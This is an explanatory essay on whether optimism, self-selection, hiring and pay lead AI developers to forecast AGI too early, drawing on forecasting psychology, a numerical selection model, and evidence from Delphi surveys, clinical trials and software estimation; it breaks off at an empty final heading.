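# Whether optimism bias among AI developers distorts their timeline estimates

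## What it means to say that AI developers' timelines are biased

A timeline estimate is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, usually the date by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance. The most debated capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and the dates depend on them. AI developers, the people and companies that build AI models, tend to give earlier dates than most other people. In early 2025, the leaders of AI companies were talking of two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047.

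Developers understand the technology and see the next generation of systems before anyone else. But they also chose to work on it and raise money on its promise, and few have a track record in forecasting. After weighing these points, 80,000 Hours thinks progress will probably be slower than company leaders expect, though perhaps by only a few years. How much to adjust developers' estimates depends on why they predict early dates.

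### A gap, an error and a bias

Optimism here means expecting a capability sooner than others do, or sooner than it arrives. It doesn't mean expecting good results, so someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2028 and be disastrous counts as an optimist.

Timelines can meet one half of that definition without meeting the other. A gap between developers' and economists' forecasts doesn't show which group is wrong, and possibly neither is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues separate three events that people forecast under one name: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its use in widespread products; and the start of measurable effects on the economy and society. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists mostly forecast the third,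 so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

A forecast is in error when it differs from what happened, and bias is a tendency for errors to fall in the same direction across many forecasts. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) compared errors of judgment to astigmatism and myopia, which need different corrections. Forecasts can contain many errors without being biased. In 2016, 352 AI experts predicted when a list of milestones would be reached, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later counted six that they had placed too early and six too late.

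A single missed date is weak evidence of bias. If a developer gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and it doesn't arrive, the developer had already given that outcome a 70% chance, so the miss doesn't show a mistake. A sceptic who gave AGI a 5% chance would have given the same outcome 95%. The miss therefore favours the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.36 to 1, and someone who began undecided between the two should now favour the sceptic by 58 to 42. Ten misses on independent events, each given a 30% chance, would be much stronger evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see all ten fail less than 3% of the time. But if ten developers all predict AGI by the same year, their misses are not independent, because they all concern the same event.

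The record of AGI forecasts is also lopsided, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Sarma and colleagues pointed out in early 2026 that no AGI forecast had yet resolved, so nobody could check whether forecasters' stated probabilities match how often they are right. Evidence about bias therefore has to come from nearer milestones and from other fields.

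### Five explanations for early dates

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared public predictions from people working specifically on AGI with those from other AI researchers and found that the medians were eighteen years apart. She offered three explanations: better information, selection, and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take even when similar tasks have overrun. Two more are strong feelings about the outcome and an interest in stating an early date. Each of the five explanations predicts something that the others do not.

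| Explanation | How it would make dates early | What would mark it out |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Developers see results before others do | Their dates hold up, and outsiders move towards them as results become public |
| Selection | People who expect fast progress join the field and stay | Recruits already hold early dates on the day they join |
| Planning fallacy | Developers picture the steps of their own plan and overlook how past plans went | Dates run early for their own projects and much less so for other people's |
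| Desire or fear | Hope or dread makes the outcome seem nearer | Among equally informed people, dates vary with how much they want or dread AGI |
| An interest in saying so | Early dates attract money, recruits or attention | Public dates come earlier than the same people's private forecasts |

Grace tried to separate her three candidate explanations by plotting, for each group, the share of predictors who expected human-level AI by a given year. The planning fallacy should shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, such as half. Selection should reproduce the other researchers' curve with extra weight on its early part. Expertise might produce a narrower range of dates, or leave some dates that no informed predictor chooses. In practice, all three would produce similar curves, and all three roughly fit the data. There were probably too few data points to rule any of them out. AI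 Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers among the statements made since 2000.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Someone may join an AI company because they already expected fast progress, then see results there that support that expectation. Part of any gap between developers' timelines and other people's may also come from bias in the other group. If optimists leave a population to join a field, the people who remain are a little too pessimistic on average. AI Impacts reasons that the larger group should shift less, so most of the distortion would be in the developers' estimates.

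Developers can have a stake in early dates without being dishonest, and public predictions can lean early even when nobody has such a stake. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a hypothetical case in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it and the others have no reason to, so a reader who collects the predictions finds only early ones. Asking everyone, instead of gathering the predictions people volunteer, removes this selection effect.

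Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating company spending as better evidence of private belief, even though it puts money at stake. The firms that invest most are often the ones with the most aggressive dates, so their forecasts and budgets reinforce each other, and a firm may spend heavily only because falling behind a rival would be ruinous. Sarma and colleagues add that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development. An early date given to raise money could then prove partly correct because the money helped developers move faster.

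### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the building and crew in a construction project. Distributional information concerns how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. People who plan their own work rely on singular information and neglect distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach. Later writers call it the inside view, and its opposite the outside view.

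Inside-view estimates tend to be too short partly because intuition doesn't add up small risks. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no crew strikes and the weather behaves. If there are ten independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Padding the schedule rarely fixes the problem because people add too little time. Wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, which is a reason to keep this explanation separate from desire. They also warned that people intensely involved in a case, as those working at AI companies are, can miss the relevance of past cases.

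Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were finishing their honours theses and asked each to predict three hand-in dates: a best guess, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and one assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average, the students' best guess was 33.9 days, but they took 55.5, and only 29.7% finished by their best guess. Even the worst-case dates, which averaged 48.6 days, were too early for about half the students. The averages exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

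The students' predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so those who expected to take longer generally did. A forecast can therefore be both informative and biased. Similarly, AI developers might know which capabilities will come first and still predict dates that are too early for all of them.

In another study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether observers predict completion times more accurately than the people doing the work. Students predicted that they would finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A separate group of 123 students, each of whom had read about one of the people doing the assignment, predicted 8.5 days on average. These observers thought much more about past delays and possible obstacles, but they were no more accurate. Their predictions were too late by slightly more than the students' own predictions were too early. If developers' estimates do turn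 out to be too early, people who predict later dates are therefore not necessarily right.

Only some of this applies to AGI. A thesis is one person's task, but an AGI date depends on a whole field, so a developer who forecasts it is partly planning their own company's work and partly guessing at rivals' work, as the observers did. AGI also requires only one team to succeed by one route, whereas a building requires every step to go right. Even if every laboratory ran late on its own schedule, the fastest could still reach AGI before the date outsiders predicted.

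The outside view also transfers badly to AI timelines. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends it only when a project is broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky gave examples of forecasts with little or no such class to draw on, including the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Forecasting AGI looks more like forecasting that cure than forecasting when a thesis will be finished. For some of these cases, they suggested changing the unit of comparison. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun. For AI, this would mean measuring how far earlier AI forecasts slipped as a share of the time they allowed. The planning fallacy itself probably applies most strongly to short-range forecasts about a company's own work, such as when its next model will be ready.

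### Unrealistic optimism and the objection to it

Talk of optimism bias often rests on the broader claim that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein had students rate their chances of various life events relative to their peers. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to win professional recognition and less likely to get a stomach ulcer. Since a whole group cannot have better chances than its own average, psychologists took this pattern as evidence of unrealistic optimism.

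Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, objected that unbiased people can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Imagine respondents who know their own future perfectly and answer on the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will fall ill circle +3. The other 94% know that their risk is zero, a little below average, and circle −1. The mean answer is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76. On the standard reading, this negative mean shows that the group is optimistic, yet everyone in it is right about their own risk. For the mean to be zero, the people who will fall ill would have to circle a number near 16, but the scale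 stops at 3.

The objection can be tested with rare good events, where the statistics alone should make people look pessimistic but real optimism should make them look optimistic. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the artefacts and found no remaining optimism. Other psychologists maintain that the pattern persists across different scales and samples, so the question is not settled.

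Weinstein's method compares people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of others without checking either against what happened, so it can find a difference even when nobody is wrong. Developers' and outsiders' timelines can likewise differ without either group being wrong. The thesis study avoids this problem because Buehler and colleagues compared each forecast with a recorded completion date.

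### Desire and fear

Many people in the field are uneasy about fast progress, which makes wishful thinking a less obvious motive. Respondents to the 2023 survey, who were published researchers and not company staff in particular, had mixed views. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* reports that 15.6% wanted much faster progress, about three times the share that wanted much slower progress, and that 27% thought the current pace appropriate. Yet between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that some experts who think superintelligence is imminent do not welcome it, and points to a call to prohibit its development until certain conditions are met. Geoffrey Hinton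 and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the methods behind current AI, signed the call.

If hope biased developers' timelines, those who dread AGI should predict it later than those who look forward to it. But fear may have the opposite effect. In two of their five studies, Harris and colleagues found that participants overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. A developer who dreads AGI could likewise overestimate the chance that it will arrive soon. Applying a finding about personal misfortunes to the arrival of a technology is a guess, but it is reason enough not to assume that fearful forecasters are unbiased.

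Fear can also change the date someone gives without distorting their beliefs. Someone who thinks that being caught unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon may plan for 2028 while thinking 2035 more likely. Buehler and colleagues make the general point that the best prediction strategy depends on how bad the consequences of each kind of error are. Without that context, the planning date looks like an overoptimistic forecast. To tell the two apart, an interviewer has to ask both what chance the person gives to each year and which year they are preparing for.

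## How self-selection and hiring could skew a company's forecasts

An AI company's forecasts can skew early even if none of its employees reason badly. It is enough that people who expect fast progress are more likely than others to apply, accept an offer and stay.

AI Impacts argues that self-selection has skewed forecasts across the whole field. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on things that have little to do with that knowledge, such as their general optimism and their reading of the history of technology. Optimists about AI are more likely to make a career of it, so AI experts give earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. The average of public predictions leans early too, because experts make most of them. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had on record, 80% polled AI or AGI researchers.

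The argument covers only forecasts that rest on personal judgement. If a forecaster extends a published trend by a stated rule, anyone can check the result, and temperament has less room to affect it. (It can still affect which trend the forecaster picks.)

*The Quality of Expertise*, a paper on why managers and policymakers should expect biased advice, reaches a similar conclusion about experts in general. It starts from the fact that people research a question only if they think the research will be fruitful. Even if people judge the value of possible projects correctly on average, they pursue the ones they rate highly, which include the ones they overrate. The resulting optimism is about their own work rather than about dates, but the two are close for someone whose work is building AGI.

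*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, goes further by not assuming any difference in temperament. Suppose people are perfectly rational and begin with the same beliefs and values, but come across different evidence. If a field's research looks more valuable to those who accept its premises, the people whose evidence favoured those premises will enter it. The essay's example is that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to a survey of philosophers. This difference is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because studying the philosophy of religion could also make people theists.

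### A model with numbers

Suppose AGI is really 30 years away. People's estimates scatter around 30 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, so the population is right on average and about two thirds of people give an answer between 20 and 40. Now suppose that only those who expect AGI in under 20 years take jobs at AI companies. They make up 16% of the population, and their average estimate is

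30 − 10 × φ(−1)/Φ(−1) ≈ 14.7 years.

Here φ(−1), about 0.242, is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation below its centre, and Φ(−1), about 0.159, is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The people who join expect AGI in half the time it will take, although they formed their estimates the same way as everyone else.

That entry rule is much too strict, because people also choose jobs for the pay, the city, the colleagues and the problems they'd get to work on. Suppose instead that people vary in their overall inclination to join, that this inclination has a correlation of only 0.3 with early estimates, and that the most inclined 16% join. The shift falls to 0.3 times its former size, and the average estimate of those who join is 25.4 years. The same weak correlation shifts the average more when a smaller share of people join. If only the most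 inclined 1% join, the average is 22.0 years.

How much people disagree to begin with matters just as much. If the standard deviation were 5 years instead of 10, a correlation of 0.3 would shift the average half as far. Selection should therefore distort forecasts of when AGI will arrive, on which informed people differ by decades, more than forecasts of something like next year's chip supply.

New staff also learn after they join. If they share their evidence and it closes 80% of the gap between their average forecast and the truth, a group with an initial average of 14.7 years ends at 26.9.

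| Who joins | Average estimate (true wait: 30 years) |
|---|---|
| People at random | 30.0 |
| Only those who expect AGI in under 20 years | 14.7 |
| The same people, after evidence closes 80% of the distance | 26.9 |
| The most inclined 16%, correlation 0.3 | 25.4 |
| The most inclined 1%, correlation 0.3 | 22.0 |

A reader of *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* objected that evidence should remove all disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know one another's current opinions, can't go on disagreeing. The reply was that researchers would have to tell each other everything they believe faster than they form new beliefs. The theorem also doesn't address evidence that is missing from a whole company. Colleagues who all joined because of similar evidence can share all of it and still lack the evidence that kept other people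 away.

Polling more staff doesn't correct the skew. In the version with the strict entry rule, joiners' estimates have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 years, so a poll of 100 of them would nearly always give an average within a year of 14.7. A poll of 10,000 would come even closer to 14.7 but no closer to 30, because a larger sample reduces random scatter without undoing the filter that everyone in it passed through. Managers could also mistake the close agreement among staff for a sign that the evidence is clear, since staff would differ from each other less than half as much as the population does.

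The model assumes that the people who join are wrong. Suppose instead that AGI really is 14.7 years away and that the people who join have seen good evidence of this, while everyone else still gives an average of about 33 years. A survey of both groups would return the same two averages as before. Asking recruits for a date on their first day would show that people with early dates join, but not whether they hold those dates because they are hopeful, have met unrepresentative evidence or are well informed.

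### Whether the gap between groups limits the bias

AI Impacts tries to estimate an upper limit on the selection bias, since nobody can measure it directly. Several factors could make experts' predicted dates earlier than other people's, and few obvious ones would make them later, so the bias is probably no larger than the whole gap between the groups' predictions. In the data AI Impacts used, this limited the bias to at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

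The ceiling holds in the simple model. Once the 16% with early dates have left, the remaining people's forecasts average 32.9 years. The gap is 18.1 years, of which 15.3 are the developers' error and 2.9 are everyone else's (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). In general, if the whole population is right on average, the developers' error equals the gap multiplied by the share of people who did not join.

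But expertise can hide a selection bias. Suppose AGI is 50 years away, the public's estimates centre on 30, and the evidence inside AI companies moves whoever sees it halfway to the truth. Randomly chosen people who saw that evidence would say 40 years. Optimists whose estimates averaged 14.7 years when they joined would say 32.4. Selection has made their average 7.6 years earlier than the random group's, yet a survey would find a gap of only half a year between them and the people who stayed outside. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could push dates either way. If it pushes them later, the selection bias could be larger than the gap between the groups.

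The forecasts of academics, the comparison group, may also be skewed. Someone who thinks AGI is 60 years off has less reason to join a company trying to build it, and more reason to stay at a university and work on something else. An academic may also worry that predicting AGI within five years would make them sound like a crank. If developers are the people in the model who expect AGI in under 20 years, and academics are those who expect it to take more than 40, the two groups average 14.7 and 45.3 years. Each group's skew accounts for half of the 30.5-year gap, so attributing the whole gap to developers' bias would make that bias look twice as large as it is.

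Some prominent sceptics of short timelines have worked at large technology companies. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named three researchers who thought AGI was still decades away. Fei-Fei Li was a professor at Stanford, but Yann LeCun was then chief scientist at Meta and Andrew Ng had co-founded Google Brain. Such companies have uses for AI besides building AGI, so they have more room for people who doubt that it is close. Selection for short timelines is probably stronger at companies whose stated purpose is to build AGI.

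Even where the ceiling holds, it limits only the error from selection. If developers and the public both forecast AGI ten years too early for some shared reason, the gap between their forecasts won't reflect that error.

### Founders and the plans they choose

Selection starts with the decision to found a company. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) modelled people who start with different beliefs and choose the action they think is most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate. Researchers who underrate an approach to AGI don't found companies on it, so the founders we observe include many who overrate theirs.

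The same mechanism affects how founders respond to results. In Van den Steen's model, people credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside events. They also think they will do better than others, and they overestimate how precise their estimates are. A founder who thinks this way might blame a missed date on a chip shortage and keep the same expectations for the next one.

Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse, and it doesn't require differences in belief. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when people rank options by uncertain estimates and choose the best one, they should expect its value to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard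 deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

The example also applies to schedules. Suppose a company is considering three routes to a new system, each of which would take five years, and its estimates for them are unbiased, with a standard deviation of one year. If it picks the route with the shortest estimate, that estimate will average 4.15 years. With ten routes, it will average about 3.5 years, so the plan will overrun by about a year and a half on average, even if nobody in the company was optimistic.

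When one option really is better than the others, the effect shrinks, though more slowly than the original paper indicated. *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small. If the options' true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, corrected from 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, corrected from 0.05, even though the decision maker picks the right option 92% of the time. A company can therefore choose the best available plan and still estimate too early a date for it.

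The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for comparable projects before choosing, and to move less reliable estimates further. Like the outside view, this works better for forecasts of a company's next model than for forecasts of AGI.

### Applicants, interviews and pay

Someone who expects AGI within five years has several reasons to apply to an AI company. They may think no other job matters as much, want to help make AGI safe, or hope to get rich. These reasons are all weaker for someone who expects AGI in 50 years. That person may still apply for the interesting work and the salary, which most employers offer whatever happens with AGI.

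Some founders of AI companies have long timelines too. Three employees of Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, left in 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Two of them, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, were guests on *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode whose description gives their timelines as 2045 or later. They still expected AI to eventually make the economy double every year or two, which is reason enough to found such a company. One example can't show how common this is, but it rules out the strict entry rule in the model. People may be drawn to AI companies more by the size of the change they expect than by its date.

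Interviews can narrow the range of forecasts further, even if no one asks about timelines. A manager who can't supervise every decision has a reason to prefer recruits who share their assumptions, since those recruits will make the choices the manager would have made. If the company's strategy assumes that much larger models will soon be much more capable, a candidate who doubts this may seem not to understand the work.

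Colleagues also influence what people say after they're hired. In a draft economic theory paper, *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) analysed how shared beliefs give rise to norms and why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs. In their model, such norms are more likely in attractive organisations, as sought-after AI companies seem to be, and can drift away from what members think. If the model applies to these companies, an employee who privately expects AGI in 2045 might talk as if it were due in 2029 and expect colleagues to do the same. The company's official forecast would then be more skewed than its employees' beliefs, and an anonymous poll would show the difference.

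Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman about a related pressure. He said majority opinion and people's incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company. His example was the belief that one's own company winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. He wasn't talking about when AGI will arrive, though an early date makes winning the race seem more urgent.

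Pay in shares or share options could sort people more directly. For example, two candidates might each have a rival offer of $400,000 in cash when an AI company offers each of them $200,000 in cash and shares currently worth $200,000. The candidate who expects the shares to triple values the package at $800,000 and accepts. The one who expects them to halve values it at $300,000 and declines. This sorting can happen without any discussion of AGI.

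*Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (Bergman and Jenter, 2005) examines whether optimism explains why firms give options to ordinary staff. The practice is puzzling under standard theory, because an employee's salary already depends on the firm's fortunes and a single employee can do little to raise the share price. In the paper's model, a firm gains from paying in equity only if employees overvalue the company and either they prefer its options to the shares on the market or the market itself overprices the shares. Optimism alone isn't enough, because employees who think the shares are a bargain can take a cash salary and buy them on the stock market.

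Bergman and Jenter's data cover 2,171 publicly traded US firms between 1992 and 2003. Firms whose shares had risen most over the previous year granted options worth $21,155 on average, compared with $7,850 at the firms whose shares had done worst. The medians were much lower, at $2,838 and $1,116, but the ratio was similar. They take this as a sign of employee optimism, because earlier research had found that staff become more hopeful about their employer after its shares rise. They also considered whether firms granted options to save cash, but found that firms with more cash granted more options.

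Part of Bergman and Jenter's analysis weakens the case for sorting, because people who are optimistic about a company may invest in it and work elsewhere. That may be wiser, since they wouldn't lose their job and savings together if the company failed. They can do this with a listed company such as Google or Meta. Outsiders usually can't buy shares in a private company so easily, and taking a job there may be an optimist's best way to get a stake. Sorting through pay should therefore be stronger at private AI companies, but this is an inference from a model of listed firms. Bergman and Jenter also didn't ask anyone what they believed, and someone can expect a company to make a fortune from ordinary software without expecting AGI soon.

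### Promotion and departures

Promotion can skew a company's forecasts in either direction. Suppose all the staff are equally good at forecasting the next year's progress, and progress turns out faster than their average forecast. The people who come closest will mostly be those who predicted faster progress than average, and they will have been right by luck. If the company promotes them for their foresight, its managers will expect faster progress than its staff do. If progress had been slower than the average forecast, the same practice would have favored people who expected slower progress.

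Managers may also reward confidence when they can't observe forecasting skill directly. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* lists confidence among the things people use to judge expertise, along with citations and how difficult someone's work looks. Rewarding confidence encourages people to show more of it than they have grounds for. In a company organised around fast progress, a confident early date probably helps a career more than a wide range of dates that runs into the 2050s, though that's a guess about how such companies work.

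The best-known departures from OpenAI seem to have removed people who expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI there, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He couldn't speak for everyone who left, but suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, and left for that reason. One might expect departures to remove sceptics instead, because someone who comes to doubt that AGI is near will think their unvested shares are worth less and their work is less urgent.

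Losing a few employees who expect AGI soon would barely change the average forecast across a large company. Suppose 1,000 employees expect AGI in 15 years on average, and 14 who expect it in five years leave. The average among those who remain rises by less than two months. The departures would matter much more if the company relied on one small team for its forecasts. In a team of 30 where 14 people expected AGI in five years and 16 expected it in 15, the average would rise from 10.3 years to 15 when the 14 left.

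Kokotajlo's account is one former employee's testimony, and other motives could explain the same departures. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling superhuman AI, said when he resigned that safety had taken second place to products. Someone could leave for that reason regardless of when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Kokotajlo described the departures as people individually giving up, not as a coordinated exit.

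Neither Kokotajlo's count nor Bergman and Jenter's data include what people believed about AGI when they were hired or when they left, so they can't show how strongly AI companies select people by their timelines. A company could find out by asking every applicant when they expect AGI before the first interview, then comparing the answers of those it turned down, those who declined its offer, those who joined and those who later left. Differences between these groups would show where the selection happens, but not whose forecasts were right.

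### Whether forecasting groups should hire by belief

Research groups that forecast AI face the same problem, and the founding of Mechanize set off an argument about it. Leong (2025), in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, posted on a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, wrote that such groups should be more careful about whom they hire. He agreed that a range of views helps a group counter bias, but thought this worked only if researchers who worried less about AI's risks didn't later use what they had learned to profit from speeding AI up.

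A critic replied that if a group hires only people committed to early AGI dates, its forecasts will repeat the beliefs it hired for. Leong answered, correctly, that he hadn't proposed this. He was concerned about what people might do after they left, which depends on their attitude to risk and their loyalties. Someone can think AGI is far off and still oppose hastening it.

The critic's concern still applies after the correction, however, because a company can skew its forecasts even if it doesn't hire people for their timelines. If people who are more worried about AI also tend to expect it sooner, then choosing staff for their worry also selects for early dates. In the model above, if a company hires the top 16% on any trait that has a 0.3 correlation with early estimates, whether that trait is enthusiasm for AI or fear of it, the group's average estimate is 4.6 years too early.

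One suggested compromise was to hire people with any view on timelines but have them agree not to start companies that would speed up AI. The critic thought such a contract would probably be illegal and that few people would sign it. The critic also thought an informal norm would be either too weak to stop anyone or strong enough to drive away people who disagreed with the group. Supporters of the compromise conceded that a group known for worrying about AI's risks will put off some applicants who don't share the worry, even if it would gladly have hired them.

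## Forecasts by technical insiders in other fields

People in other technical fields have forecast progress in their own work for decades, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Comparing those forecasts with outcomes shows how often insiders' dates are too early, and under what conditions they are too late.

### Technology surveys in Germany and Austria

Governments have often forecast technology with Delphi surveys. The organisers of a Delphi question anonymous panellists over several rounds, control what the panellists learn about one another's answers, and take the average of the last round as the group's judgement (Rowe and Wright, 2001, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*).

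*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses the 1993 German and 1998 Austrian Delphi surveys to examine whether such surveys should rely on top specialists or on a wider circle. The more highly panellists rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic their assessments were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than those in academia or public administration. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and whether it could lead the market.

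Tichy didn't check the panellists' answers against what later happened, so this gap, like the one between AI companies and universities, doesn't show which group was wrong. Tichy attributes the specialists' optimism to personal involvement and to underestimating how hard it is to turn an invention into a product and get people to use it. The optimism was stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, where technical knowledge should give specialists the smallest advantage, and this supports Tichy's explanation. But it also makes the result harder to apply to AGI, which would be about as pioneering as a technology can be.

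The Austrian panellists may also have had a stake in their answers. *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (Tichy, 2001) explains that the government wanted to find market niches that Austria could dominate within 15 years, and that the survey relied on the people developing the technologies. A panellist who made their own field sound promising might have hoped to attract public money to it.

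Specialists may keep their influence through repeated rounds. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) examined how expertise affected answers in a later German Delphi, across more than 1,000 topics in 12 fields of technology. In most of the fields, panellists with less expertise were less likely to return for the second round. Those with more expertise were less willing to move towards the average. If specialists tend to forecast early dates, the final average may therefore be early too.

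### Clinical investigators and their own trials

Clinical trials have registered completion dates and public results, so researchers can check investigators' forecasts. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each respondent gave the probability that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish collecting its main data by the registered date. The number of trials checked differs by question because some results took longer to appear.

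| Event | Trials checked | Mean forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators were too optimistic on all three questions, and far more so about time than about the other two. But a trial that closed even a day late counted as late, so the 13.4% doesn't measure how long the delays were.

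Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.25 on the treatment's benefit, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on completion dates, so they would have done better on the last two by always answering 50%.

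The investigators could partly predict whether their treatments would work. Given one trial that found a significant benefit and one that didn't, their forecasts ranked the two correctly about 76% of the time. For completion dates the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. AI developers might similarly be good at judging which methods will work but poor at judging how long the work will take.

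The low response rate makes the exact figures uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues also didn't pay for accuracy, and they note that some investigators may have projected confidence they didn't feel. On the other hand, trials with good results may have reported sooner, which would make the investigators' real record on that question worse than the table suggests.

A whole field may share these errors, so they don't necessarily come from being an insider. In an earlier neurology study that Benjamin and colleagues cite, investigators who worked on the trials were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts.

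### Software estimates and temperament

Software projects cost about 30% more than planned on average, according to research cited by Jørgensen and Faugli in *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*. They wanted to know whether a company could find more realistic estimators by giving its engineers a personality test for optimism. The answer matters for AI companies too, because AI Impacts suggested that generally optimistic people are more likely to enter the AI field.

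Jørgensen and Faugli asked fourteen senior project managers at a Norwegian company to estimate the hours needed for the same project, then tested whether they generally expect good things to happen. The correlation between the managers' optimism and their estimates was −0.17, meaning the optimists gave slightly lower estimates, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also had 25 software students predict their exam marks and take a test of how they explain good and bad events. The student with the most pessimistic score made the most overoptimistic prediction.

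Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke, in *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, tried a wider set of indicators. For every pair of engineers in a study, they guessed that the one who looked more optimistic on a given indicator would also make the more optimistic prediction. Random guessing would be right half the time. Guesses based on the two personality tests were right in 45% to 60% of pairs, depending on the test and the task. When the guesses were based on how optimistic people said their own estimates were, 56% were right.

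Twenty professional programmers each estimated the effort for five tasks and then completed them. Their optimism on the first three tasks was the best predictor of their optimism on the last two, correctly identifying the more optimistic of two programmers in 68% of pairs. Confidence was the next best predictor, at 61%. Most of the programmers thought it at least 60% likely that the actual effort would be within 10% of their estimate, but this happened only 15% of the time. A manager who trusts the most confident estimator may therefore be choosing one of the more optimistic ones.

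These studies are small, but they suggest that an optimistic temperament does little to make people's estimates too low. In the earlier model of recruitment, selecting the top 16% of people on a trait that correlates at 0.17 with early dates makes the average estimate 2.6 years too early, compared with 15.3 years when selecting directly on timelines. If AI companies do attract people who forecast early dates, those people's beliefs about AI are a more likely reason than their temperament.

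Task length seems to matter more than temperament. The five programming tasks took 30 to 60 hours in total, and the median estimate was only 14% below the actual effort. Jørgensen and colleagues note that estimates for small tasks are often only slightly optimistic, or even pessimistic.

Optimism may also depend on how far away the result is. At the start of the semester, 16 of the 25 students expected an A or a B. Just after the examination, when they could no longer affect their marks, only five did. Nine students got an A or a B, so the group had gone from too optimistic to slightly too pessimistic. The early predictions may have served as motivation, or the students may have learned more about their own performance.

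### Employees betting on their company's goals

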